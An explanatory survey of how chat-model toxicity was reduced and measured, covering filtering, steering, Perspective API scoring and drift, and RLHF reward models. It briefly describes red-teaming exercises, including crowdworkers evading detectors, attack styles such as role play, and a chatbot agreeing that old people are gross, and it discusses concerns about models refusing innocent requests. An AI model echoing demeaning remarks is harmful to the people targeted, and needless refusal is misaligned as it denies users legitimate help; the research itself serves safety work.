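# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to reduce toxic replies from chat models

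## Toxic replies and how developers dealt with them before RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model, a program that answers people in ordinary language, on human judgements of which of its replies are better. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, keep to the facts, and rarely give toxic replies, meaning ones that are insulting, hateful, threatening or demeaning. Before RLHF was applied to toxicity, researchers tried several other remedies between 2019 and 2021, and the shortcomings of those remedies help explain what RLHF added.

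### What counts as a toxic reply

Much of the research takes its definition of toxicity from the Perspective API, a program from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a text is. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, instead asked crowdworkers whether a message would be acceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". In one mild example from their data, one speaker cooks now and then but prefers reading, and the other answers "reading the menu doesnt count". The reply contains no rude words and is a jibe only because of what came before it.

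Toxic replies are only one kind of harmful reply. A polite reply that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine is harmful but not toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) also exclude stereotypes from toxicity, since some biases show up only in statistics across many outputs. They warn that toxicity is partly subjective. Raters from different cultures disagree about it, most easily over sarcasm and angry political talk.

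### Why a base model produces toxic text

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained how to behave. Its developers train it to guess the next word, or fragment of a word, on a web page, so it learns to predict an insult where one is the most likely continuation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this training goal is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

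In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured toxicity in both training data and model output. They estimated that 4.3% of the roughly eight million documents used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, were toxic by Perspective's score. That is about 340,000 documents, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit forums. They then gave several models the first halves of sentences from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each. When the opening was harmless, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the prompts, and the much larger GPT-3 did so for 50%. A single continuation is toxic far less often, because these figures count the worst of 25 attempts. When the opening was itself toxic, the figures rose to 88% for GPT-2 and 87% for GPT-3.

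The training text seems to be the cause. Gehman and colleagues found that training GPT-2 further on toxic documents raised the 48% figure to 77%, while training it further on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%.

Another weakness of chatbots that learn from online conversation is that they tend to agree with people. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) worked with BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot trained largely on Reddit discussions. BlenderBot agreed with a tester who called old people gross.

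### Three kinds of human work

People use "manual review" for three different jobs. In the strict sense, it means reading a model's text and deciding what to block, remove or rewrite, before or after users see it. Reviewers can have little time to do this. Xu and colleagues recall that Microsoft retired Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, in less than a day because of its sexist and racist tweets.

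Developers also cleaned the training text, which nobody can do by hand at web scale. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) had 366 gigabytes of text, which they considered infeasible to read in full. They used an automatic filter, and eleven of their colleagues at the company Cohere read a sample of the text to check the filter's results.

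Developers can also use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to imitate good replies that people have written or chosen. These datasets are small compared with web text, ranging from 80 answers in one early experiment to examples for about 13,000 prompts in the work of Ouyang and colleagues.

The work of reading replies grows with the number of conversations, and the work of cleaning data grows with the number of documents, but a team can write a set of answers once and train on it. Whether RLHF saves labour therefore depends on which of these three jobs it is meant to replace.

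### Automatic methods and their weaknesses

The crudest automatic method is a list of banned words, which lets through many insults and removes a good deal of harmless writing. A developer can apply the list to the model by setting the probability of every listed word to zero. When Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2, the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 43%. Xu and colleagues tried two lists on BlenderBot. An automatic classifier flagged 10.0% of the chatbot's replies to Reddit discussions without a list, and 9.1% and 7.9% with the two lists. The chatbot could still form offensive replies from permitted words. A developer can also apply a list to the training text and drop every document that contains a listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined how this had affected C4, a widely used collection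 of web pages. The list had cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, and had disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities.

Ngo and colleagues designed a filter to remove documents from training data based on the views they expressed rather than their vocabulary. They wrote trigger phrases, short statements of the racist or jingoistic rhetoric they wanted to remove, and added each phrase to an excerpt from the beginning of every document. A language model then calculated how probable the phrase was after that excerpt. The filter discarded documents for which this probability was high, because they probably shared the phrase's outlook. Together with a word list, the filter removed 3.7% of the data, and models trained on the remainder had lower maximum toxicity scores. But the filter was imprecise. Human evaluators judged 9.4% of the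 documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of those marked to keep. About 83% of the documents marked for removal were harmless, and nearly 6% either explained hateful views or argued against them.

Stricter filtering does not eliminate toxic replies either. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective's scores to remove 78% of the documents in C4 and trained a model on the rest. When the model generated 25 continuations per prompt, the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% to 17%, and the share for toxic prompts fell from 87% to 41%. Xu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a model trained without examples of abuse has no example of how to answer it. People are often abusive towards chatbots, and such a model may simply copy the abuse back.

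In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) corrected GPT-3 after training, without changing its original training text. They chose eight sensitive topics, wrote down the position the model ought to take on each, and composed 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects, and ten addressed topics where the model had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" A professional writer wrote the answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. Fine-tuning on these 80 examples lowered toxicity scores at every model size, most of all in the largest model. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. That helped less, so well-written text alone does not explain the improvement. Accuracy on most standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

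These results are striking for 80 answers, though the test questions came from the same eight topics. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions reflect one American cultural perspective, and that writing a separate set for each of the world's cultures would be very hard. New associations also replaced some old ones. For example, the word that the largest model most often attached to Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) welcomes the human involvement but objects that it requires a lot of labour, time and money.

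Steering leaves the main model unchanged and uses a second model to influence its choice of words. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) expresses this as *p*(*x*|*a*) ∝ *p*(*x*) *p*(*a*|*x*), where *x* is a piece of text and *a* is the desired quality, such as civility. The main model supplies *p*(*x*), how likely the text is in general, and a small classifier supplies *p*(*a*|*x*), how likely that text is to be civil. At each step, the method adjusts the main model's internal state to make text that the classifier rates as civil more likely. Gehman and colleagues found this among the most effective methods they tried. Only 17% of harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, but they sampled 10 continuations per prompt for this method instead of 25, which lowers the figure. They used the smaller sample because each continuation took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2.

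*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steers a language model with two small ones, an "expert" tuned on desirable text and an "anti-expert" tuned on toxic text. A word gets a high probability only if it is likely under the expert and unlikely under the anti-expert. Because the method works only on the main model's output probabilities, the small models can steer one as large as GPT-3. Its effect varies with the model, however. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that on three openly available models, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, DExperts gave less consistent results than text distilled from GPT-2 XL to detoxify other models.

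Steering also reproduces the biases of the toxicity detector. Detectors often mistake African American English, or any mention of a minority, for abuse. According to *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), models steered away from toxicity therefore avoid both, and they become worse at continuing text in that dialect. Welbl and colleagues found similar harm across a broader range of models and groups, and from data filtering as well as steering. This harm is probably the most serious objection to the early methods, because a falling toxicity score conceals it.

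The last of these methods uses people as attackers. Dinan and colleagues built a detector of offensive messages and paid crowdworkers to get past it with messages the workers considered offensive. They retrained the detector on the thousand messages that got past it in each round, then asked the workers to try again. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 and then 1.6. The workers also replaced most of their swearing with negation and figures of speech. When the researchers next asked for offensive replies within a conversation, the score rose to 2.89, since workers could now imply an insult without stating it. Trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults is now called red teaming.

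Xu and colleagues collected 5,784 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies, and used them to train a classifier that screened both sides of BlenderBot's conversations. When the classifier judged a message unsafe, BlenderBot changed the subject to something like paddleboarding. The researchers tested the system on 180 hostile conversations held out of the training data. Human judges accepted 55.0% of BlenderBot's replies without the classifier and 94.4% with it. In friendly conversations, the classifier intervened in only 0.3% of replies, and people found the chatbot about as engaging as before. The 94.4% figure somewhat overstates the system's safety because the test conversations were collected in the same exercise as the training data, and a new style of attack might succeed more often.

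Another practical difficulty is that the guard is a separate program, so anyone who runs an openly released chatbot can leave it out. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to make the chatbot itself safer by replacing unsafe examples in its training data with changes of subject. Judges accepted 75.6% of the resulting replies, compared with 87.2% when the classifier that had picked out those unsafe examples was used as a separate guard.

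### RLHF in outline

RLHF also changes the model itself, but it trains the model towards whichever of its own replies people prefer, rather than towards a stock response as Xu and colleagues did. Christiano and colleagues developed the technique in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, applied it to language models that summarised text. Ouyang and colleagues then used it to train GPT-3 to follow a broad range of written instructions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

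Their procedure has three steps:

1. Labellers, people paid to write or judge replies, write examples of good replies to a range of prompts. The developers fine-tune the base model on these examples, which is ordinary SFT.
2. The fine-tuned model produces several replies to each of many prompts, and labellers rank them from best to worst. Each ranking yields comparisons, judgements that one reply is better than another. From these the developers train a reward model, which gives any reply a score that predicts what labellers would prefer.
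3. The chat model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for the first two steps. The contractors ranked replies to about 33,000 prompts. The third step used another 31,000 prompts but needed no human labels, because the reward model replaced the labellers. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's replies and repeat the second and third steps.

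None of the three steps specifically targets toxicity. Insulting replies become rarer only if labellers rank them below civil ones and the reward model learns this preference well enough to apply it to replies no labeller has seen.

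## How the toxicity of replies is measured

Xu and colleagues could ask people to judge BlenderBot's replies because their test had only 180 conversations. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, which gave them 2.5 million texts from a single model, too many for people to read. Researchers therefore leave most of the scoring to a toxicity classifier, a program that rates how toxic a text is. For most of the past decade they have used the Perspective API, which is free and answers in about a tenth of a second. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. Much of the evidence that RLHF reduces toxicity is therefore evidence that it lowers a classifier's score, and its strength depends on how accurate the classifier is.

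### From human ratings to a score

To build a classifier, developers have people read many online comments and mark the toxic ones. They then train a model to predict those marks from the text alone. The version of Perspective that Gehman and colleagues used was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Given one toxic and one harmless comment picked at random, it scored the toxic one higher about 97% of the time.

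Jigsaw's published definition counts a comment as toxic only if it is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, the rating instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition.

Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1, and researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability, because Jigsaw adjusts the raw scores to match how often texts with a given score are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw makes this adjustment on a collection in which half the texts are toxic, which doesn't resemble a real model's output.

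The objection matters because, for a model that rarely gives toxic replies, a count of replies scoring above 0.5 may consist largely of false alarms. Suppose the adjustment works perfectly, so that 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 in the balanced collection are toxic. A toxic text is then nine times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. If a chat model gives a toxic reply 1% of the time, the odds that a reply is toxic are 1 to 99. Among its replies that score 0.9, the odds rise to 9 to 99, so only about 8% of them are toxic. The score can still rank texts from more to less toxic.

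Perspective also seems to be less accurate on machine-written text. Three researchers on Gehman and colleagues' team judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the outputs. The samples are small, but one would expect such a gap from a classifier trained on people's comments. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so it would miss an insult in the third paragraph of a long answer unless the researcher had split the answer up.

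### RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen

Gehman and colleagues built the RealToxicityPrompts dataset from sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored the sentences with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, because a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, with an average length of about twelve tokens (words or fragments of words). Perspective rated 21,744 of these prompts as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic. In a test, the model continues each prompt for up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores only the continuation.

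Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts for which every model they tried, including the ones they had detoxified, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were innocuous and ended with an open quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

RealToxicityPrompts gives a model half a sentence from a web page to complete, which imitates autocomplete, one of the applications its designers had in mind. A chat model normally receives a question or an instruction, so a low score is only indirect evidence of how it responds to users.

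In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen et al. (2022) focused on toxic statements that contain no rude words. They collected example sentences about 13 minority groups, taking harmless ones from blogs and news articles and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They then gave GPT-3 several examples at a time, and it wrote a similar sentence. Of the 274,186 statements this produced, about half were meant to be toxic, and 98.2% contained no slurs or swearwords.

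For about 14,000 of the statements, they also used an existing toxicity classifier to guide GPT-3's choice of words. At each step, the method gave equal weight to a word's probability under GPT-3 and to how strongly it pushed the classifier towards the wrong label. In a smaller comparison, the classifier mislabelled 26.4% of the sentences written this way, compared with 16.8% of those GPT-3 wrote unaided.

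Researchers originally used ToxiGen to test classifiers by checking their output against the labels on its statements. These labels can be wrong because each statement takes its label from the examples in GPT-3's prompt. When people rated a sample of the statements that GPT-3 wrote unaided, they agreed with 95.2% of the "harmless" labels but only 67.7% of the "toxic" ones. Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore had three people rate each of 792 statements to create a more reliable test set.

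### Why a per-reply rate and a per-prompt rate differ

Papers that use RealToxicityPrompts usually report two figures, both based on 25 continuations per prompt:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. For GPT-2 on harmless prompts it was 0.51.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations counts as toxic. This is the source of GPT-2's 48% in the previous section.

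Some benchmarks also include the toxic fraction, which is the share of all continuations that count as toxic. Toxicity probability, by contrast, is a rate per prompt.

If every continuation has a 1% chance of being toxic, whatever the prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among 25 for a prompt is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. A paper could truthfully report this model's toxicity as 1% or as 22%. The second figure would be 4.9% with five samples per prompt and 9.6% with ten. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a Google language model, notes that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be very problematic for applications.

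The formula cannot reliably convert published figures from one kind to the other, because real prompts are not equally risky. A second model that always replies toxically to one prompt in a hundred and never to the rest would also have a per-reply rate of 1%, but its per-prompt rate would be 1% rather than 22%. If all prompts carried the same risk, GPT-2's per-prompt rate of 48% would mean a per-reply rate of about 2.6%. Any unevenness in risk makes the true per-reply rate higher, in principle up to 48%.

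Average maximum toxicity depends on how many outputs are sampled for each prompt, so papers can report different figures for the same model. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the large version of GPT-2 a score of 0.192 on RealToxicityPrompts, using the maximum of four samples. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) quotes 0.527 for the same model, using the maximum of 25. Differences in the choice of prompts and the date of scoring may also account for some of the gap.

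### Scores that change when the classifier does

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change, and earlier versions had known biases. But researchers could not choose which version they used, and Jigsaw did not announce every update.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The text was the same as in 2020, but the number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, and the number of full sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to about 5,000.

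The same team rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark for comparing language models, when the benchmark was barely six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the drift mattered most for comparisons in the middle and lower parts of the ranking.

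Researchers commonly introduced a subtler error by scoring new continuations with the current API but sorting the prompts by their 2020 scores. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look safer than they did when the prompts were rescored too, probably because a prompt had to be more extreme to count as toxic in 2023, and more extreme prompts draw more toxic continuations.

Drift can also inflate the apparent benefit of a new training method. Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that their method reduced toxicity by 62% compared with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind the first RLHF chat models. They took PPO's average maximum toxicity, 0.218, from earlier work, but measured their own model's, 0.082, with the API of late 2023. When they used the newer API on a model trained with a third method, Quark, its average maximum toxicity fell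 from the published 0.196 to 0.148, and its toxicity probability fell from 3.5% to 1.8%. Nobody had retrained the Quark model, so some of the 62% is probably due to the change in the classifier.

### False alarms and missed insults

A classifier learns whatever patterns separate the comments marked as toxic from the rest, including misleading patterns. People who mention a minority online are often attacking it. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a dataset in which more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic. A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating the group's name as a sign of toxicity.

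Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early tests of Perspective, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later researchers found that Perspective also too often flagged slurs that a community had reclaimed. Perspective is biased against African American English, and Sap and colleagues in 2019 and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* in 2021 documented the same problem in academic classifiers. Scores also differ between languages. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

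These classifiers also miss hatred expressed in polite language. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that some popular classifiers did not flag a claim that a group had been bred for sport and entertainment, while others flagged a sentence condemning racism and sexism. Further training on ToxiGen raised one classifier's scores on three sets of human-written text from 0.60, 0.60 and 0.47 to 0.71, 0.67 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The classifier still made many mistakes after this training.

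*Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, by Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser, compares Perspective with a classifier trained on ToxiGen. On comments collected by Jigsaw, Perspective was right 91% of the time and the ToxiGen classifier 82%. On ToxiGen's statements, Perspective was right 62% of the time and the ToxiGen classifier 87%. Both sets were balanced, so guessing would have scored 50%. Each classifier did better on text from its own source. The gap on ToxiGen probably exaggerates Perspective's weakness, because the 30,000 statements are too many to have come from the human-checked part of the dataset, and the automatic "toxic" labels are often wrong. Even so, a model that has only stopped swearing could get a good Perspective score while still demeaning people.

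Such errors are harder to notice when researchers use one classifier for several purposes. They have used Perspective to filter training data, to label prompts, and as the reward in training. Wu and colleagues trained a model to lower its Perspective score and then reported that score as their measure of toxicity. This training rewards a model equally for harmless text and for toxic text that Perspective scores as harmless, and measuring again with Perspective cannot distinguish the two.

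### Context and disagreement

"Yes, I agree" is a toxic reply if the other person has just said that some group of people should not exist. A classifier that is given only the reply cannot detect this. Classifiers can also wrongly label a reply as toxic when it quotes an insult in order to reject it.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues built a classifier that reads the earlier turns of a conversation as well as the reply, and trained it on hostile dialogues collected by Dinan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. It classified 87% of the test replies correctly but still had trouble with replies that agree with a toxic statement, the case that motivated it. The researchers also cite studies in which showing raters the context changed too few verdicts to affect the data much, and others in which context made a classifier err more often. Context may matter more for chat models than those results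 suggest, because chat models tend to agree with people.

People can read the whole conversation and still disagree about whether a reply is toxic. Three raters labelled each ToxiGen test statement as toxic, harmless or ambiguous. All three agreed on 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed on 93%. Agreement would presumably be higher on open abuse, since ToxiGen's statements are subtle by design.

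A majority vote gives a comment the same label whether the raters split two to one or all agree. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a score should show how much people agree, which Perspective's does not. They add that raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect how they label borderline cases. Jigsaw published little about who its raters were, so outsiders can measure Perspective's bias against a dialect but cannot tell whether it comes from the raters, their instructions or the comments they read.

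### Human raters, model judges and the end of Perspective

Human raters remain the best check on a classifier. They can follow a conversation, recognise an implied insult and explain whom it demeans. Hartvigsen and colleagues asked raters whether the writer seemed to intend harm, which group the statement concerned and whether it contained a flattering stereotype. A single score doesn't record these details. They also asked how harmful each statement would be if a person had written it and if an AI had. The answers were about the same, which is some reason to apply standards developed for human comments to chatbots. Human rating is expensive, however, and Pozzobon and colleagues point out that people who read abuse all day risk lasting psychological harm. A practical compromise is to have people rate a sample of the replies and report how often the classifier agreed with them.

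Researchers can also use a language model as a judge. They give it a definition of toxicity and the text, optionally with the preceding conversation, and ask for a verdict. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among players of romance games, used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as judges alongside Perspective and other conventional classifiers. A judge can apply whatever definition suits the study and take context into account. Its verdicts also depend on the wording of the instructions and the version of the model, so Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish their instructions and settings. A judge can be wrong even when it has the context, so researchers need to check its agreement with human raters, as with Perspective.

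Researchers who measure toxicity with Perspective urgently need to choose another tool because the service is about to close. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. In October 2026 the API still works for those who have access, but Jigsaw stopped taking new requests in February and will not help users move to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone product. Researchers were slow to switch, and *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared in January, still used Perspective to score models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, while acknowledging its biases.

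Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the replacements without testing them and found none satisfactory. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and according to its documentation it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 categories, but OpenAI can change the underlying model, which could cause the same drift that Pozzobon and colleagues found. Llama Guard from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google are open models that take a written policy as part of their input. Anyone can keep a fixed copy, but teams that write different policies will measure different things.

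For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open classifiers with stated versions and calibrated scores. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Those scores can still serve as a baseline for old text, but from January 2027 nobody will be able to score a new model's replies with Perspective, the classifier used for most of the earlier results.

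## From human comparisons to a reward score

RLHF also depends on an automatic score, which comes from a reward model. This model learns from comparisons between replies to the same prompt, whereas Perspective learned from ratings of single comments. How much the score reflects toxicity depends on what the developers told labellers to prefer and how many of the prompts invited a toxic reply.

### One toxic prompt in three labelling projects

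Suppose someone asks a chat model for a cruel joke about old people. One reply tells the joke, another tells a gentle one about lost reading glasses, a third politely declines, and a fourth declines with a lecture. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each described how they collected comparisons, and each project would have handled this request differently.

Ouyang and colleagues used 33,207 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. Customers had typed 26,584 of them into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and labellers had written the rest. Nobody was deliberately looking for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, and only about 7% of the prompts touched on sensitive content.

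For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of *K* replies contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four replies and 36 for nine. The full set of prompts therefore yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, since each reply appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

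Ouyang and colleagues wanted labellers to take toxic or biased language into account, but for the training data they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order. A labeller following the training rule could well rank the cruel joke first, since the customer asked for one. Under the evaluation rule, the gentle joke or the polite refusal would usually rank first, although labellers could still favour a much more helpful reply if it was only slightly more harmful and little was at stake.

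Ouyang and colleagues say that they cared most about harmlessness, but that training a model to refuse raised questions they left for later work. A model might start refusing innocent requests, and some customers have good reasons to want toxic text, such as training a toxicity detector. As a result, the reward model learned a different standard from the one the evaluators applied. InstructGPT's training data could discourage unrequested insults, but it did little to teach the model to refuse requests for them.

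Anthropic deliberately collected toxic exchanges. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues gave crowdworkers two tasks. In one, workers asked a chat model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, they tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things and chose the more harmful reply. Each conversation continued from the chosen reply and typically produced about four comparisons. Workers also indicated how strong their preference was, and the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

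In the second task, a worker would have typed the request for a cruel joke and picked the cruellest answer. In training, the reply the worker passed over counts as the better one. Bai and colleagues had people select the worse reply partly because they wanted to find out how far someone could push the model. In early trials, some workers who had to provoke the model and then pick its least harmful reply got confused and made errors.

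When people pick the worse reply, every conversation has already gone wrong after the first turn, and often neither reply is a good example. Such comparisons teach a reward model what to avoid, but not how a thoughtful assistant would answer someone who keeps pressing for abuse. Bai and colleagues advise others to have people pick the better reply instead.

Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons in three batches. The first contained 44,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 from attempts to provoke harmful replies. For the second, the chat model usually drafted 16 candidate replies, and an early reward model picked which ones to show workers. That batch had 52,000 comparisons on helpfulness and only 2,000 on harm. For the third, they retrained the reward model and the chat model roughly once a week for five weeks and had workers compare the latest models' replies. A reward model becomes less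 reliable as the chat model's replies grow less like the ones it was trained on, and fresh comparisons counter this. But all 22,000 comparisons in the third batch concerned helpfulness, so the weekly retraining added no evidence about toxic replies.

Meta's method for Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chat model, came closest to what Bai and colleagues recommended. Labellers wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe replies, combining a type of risk, such as hateful content, with a style of attack, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. They then chose the safer of two replies from different versions of the model, so they would pick either a refusal or the gentle joke over the cruel one. They rated the difference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Helpfulness was a separate task with its own guidelines. Meta collected new comparisons every week and ended up with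 more than a million across both tasks.

For the safety comparisons, labellers also recorded whether each reply was safe. Both replies were safe in 47% of the pairs, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. In the remaining 35%, both were unsafe, so the preferred reply was the less bad of the two.

### The loss function and a worked example

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train chat models with up to 175 billion, because a reward model of the largest size needed much more computation and could be unstable to train.

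For each comparison, the reward model scores both replies, and the developers calculate a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labeller's choice:

loss = −log σ(*r*_preferred − *r*_rejected), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*)

The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the first reply. Suppose the reward model gives the gentle joke 2.0 and the cruel joke 0.5. The gap is 1.5, which σ converts into a predicted 82% chance that a labeller would choose the gentle joke. If the labeller chose it, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the labeller chose the cruel joke, the gap is −1.5 and the loss is 1.70.

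Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss. Each comparison pushes on the gap between the two replies' scores with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the reply the labeller rejected. In this example, that probability is 0.18 when the model was right and 0.82 when it was wrong, so a mistake produces a correction about four and a half times as strong. For a ranking of several replies, Ouyang and colleagues average the loss over all the pairs.

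The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave every loss unchanged, so a score of 2.0 can't be interpreted on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that replies written by labellers averaged zero, but zero is only a convenient reference point, and no score separates toxic replies from harmless ones. When both replies in a pair are insulting, training still raises the score of the milder insult relative to the harsher one, and the comparison doesn't record that the milder one is also unacceptable.

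### How well the score predicts people's choices

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns more than the habits of particular labellers by dividing their labellers into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups' comparisons, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the other labellers. The small drop suggests that the labellers shared most of their preferences. But they had all passed the same screening test, so the result may not apply to people from a different background.

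No reward model could do very much better than 72% accuracy, because the labellers often disagree. Two of them chose the same reply in only 72.6% of comparisons. At that rate, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would be right between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few comparisons or spread evenly over all of them. Most of the reward model's apparent errors therefore reflect real disagreement between people.

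These figures cover every kind of prompt, from brainstorming to summarising, and don't show how well the score picks out toxic replies. For a more direct test, Bai and colleagues applied their reward model to the hostile conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected with other chatbots in 2020. It gave clearly lower scores to the replies marked as harmful, so it had learned something about toxicity that also applied to chatbots outside its training data.

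Accuracy also depends on how different the two replies are. Meta's safety reward model chose correctly in 94% of the pairs that labellers rated "significantly better" and 55% of those they rated "negligibly better", where guessing would get 50%. Such a score is therefore likely to separate open abuse from a civil answer quite reliably, but to be nearly useless for choosing between a civil answer and a faintly condescending one. Bai and colleagues saw accuracy decline as the chat model improved. Their final reward model was right on 74% of the comparisons from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

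### One score for everything

The simplest way to make the score sensitive to toxicity is to put enough comparisons about toxic replies into the training data. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on both their helpfulness and harm datasets, and tested different proportions of the two. When they used only one dataset, the model did far worse than chance on comparisons from the other.

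A result below chance means that the model had learned a rule that picks the wrong reply more often than the right one on the other task. In the helpfulness data, the better reply is generally the one that does what the user asks. When the user asks for a cruel joke, the same rule selects the cruel joke. A developer who collects only ordinary helpfulness comparisons may therefore get a score that favours toxic replies to toxic requests.

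Training on a mixture of the two kinds of data largely solved the problem, especially in large models. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a reward model may first identify the kind of request and then apply the matching standard. Large models were also less sensitive to the balance between the two kinds of data. When the researchers gave the harm comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model (13 million parameters) but only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

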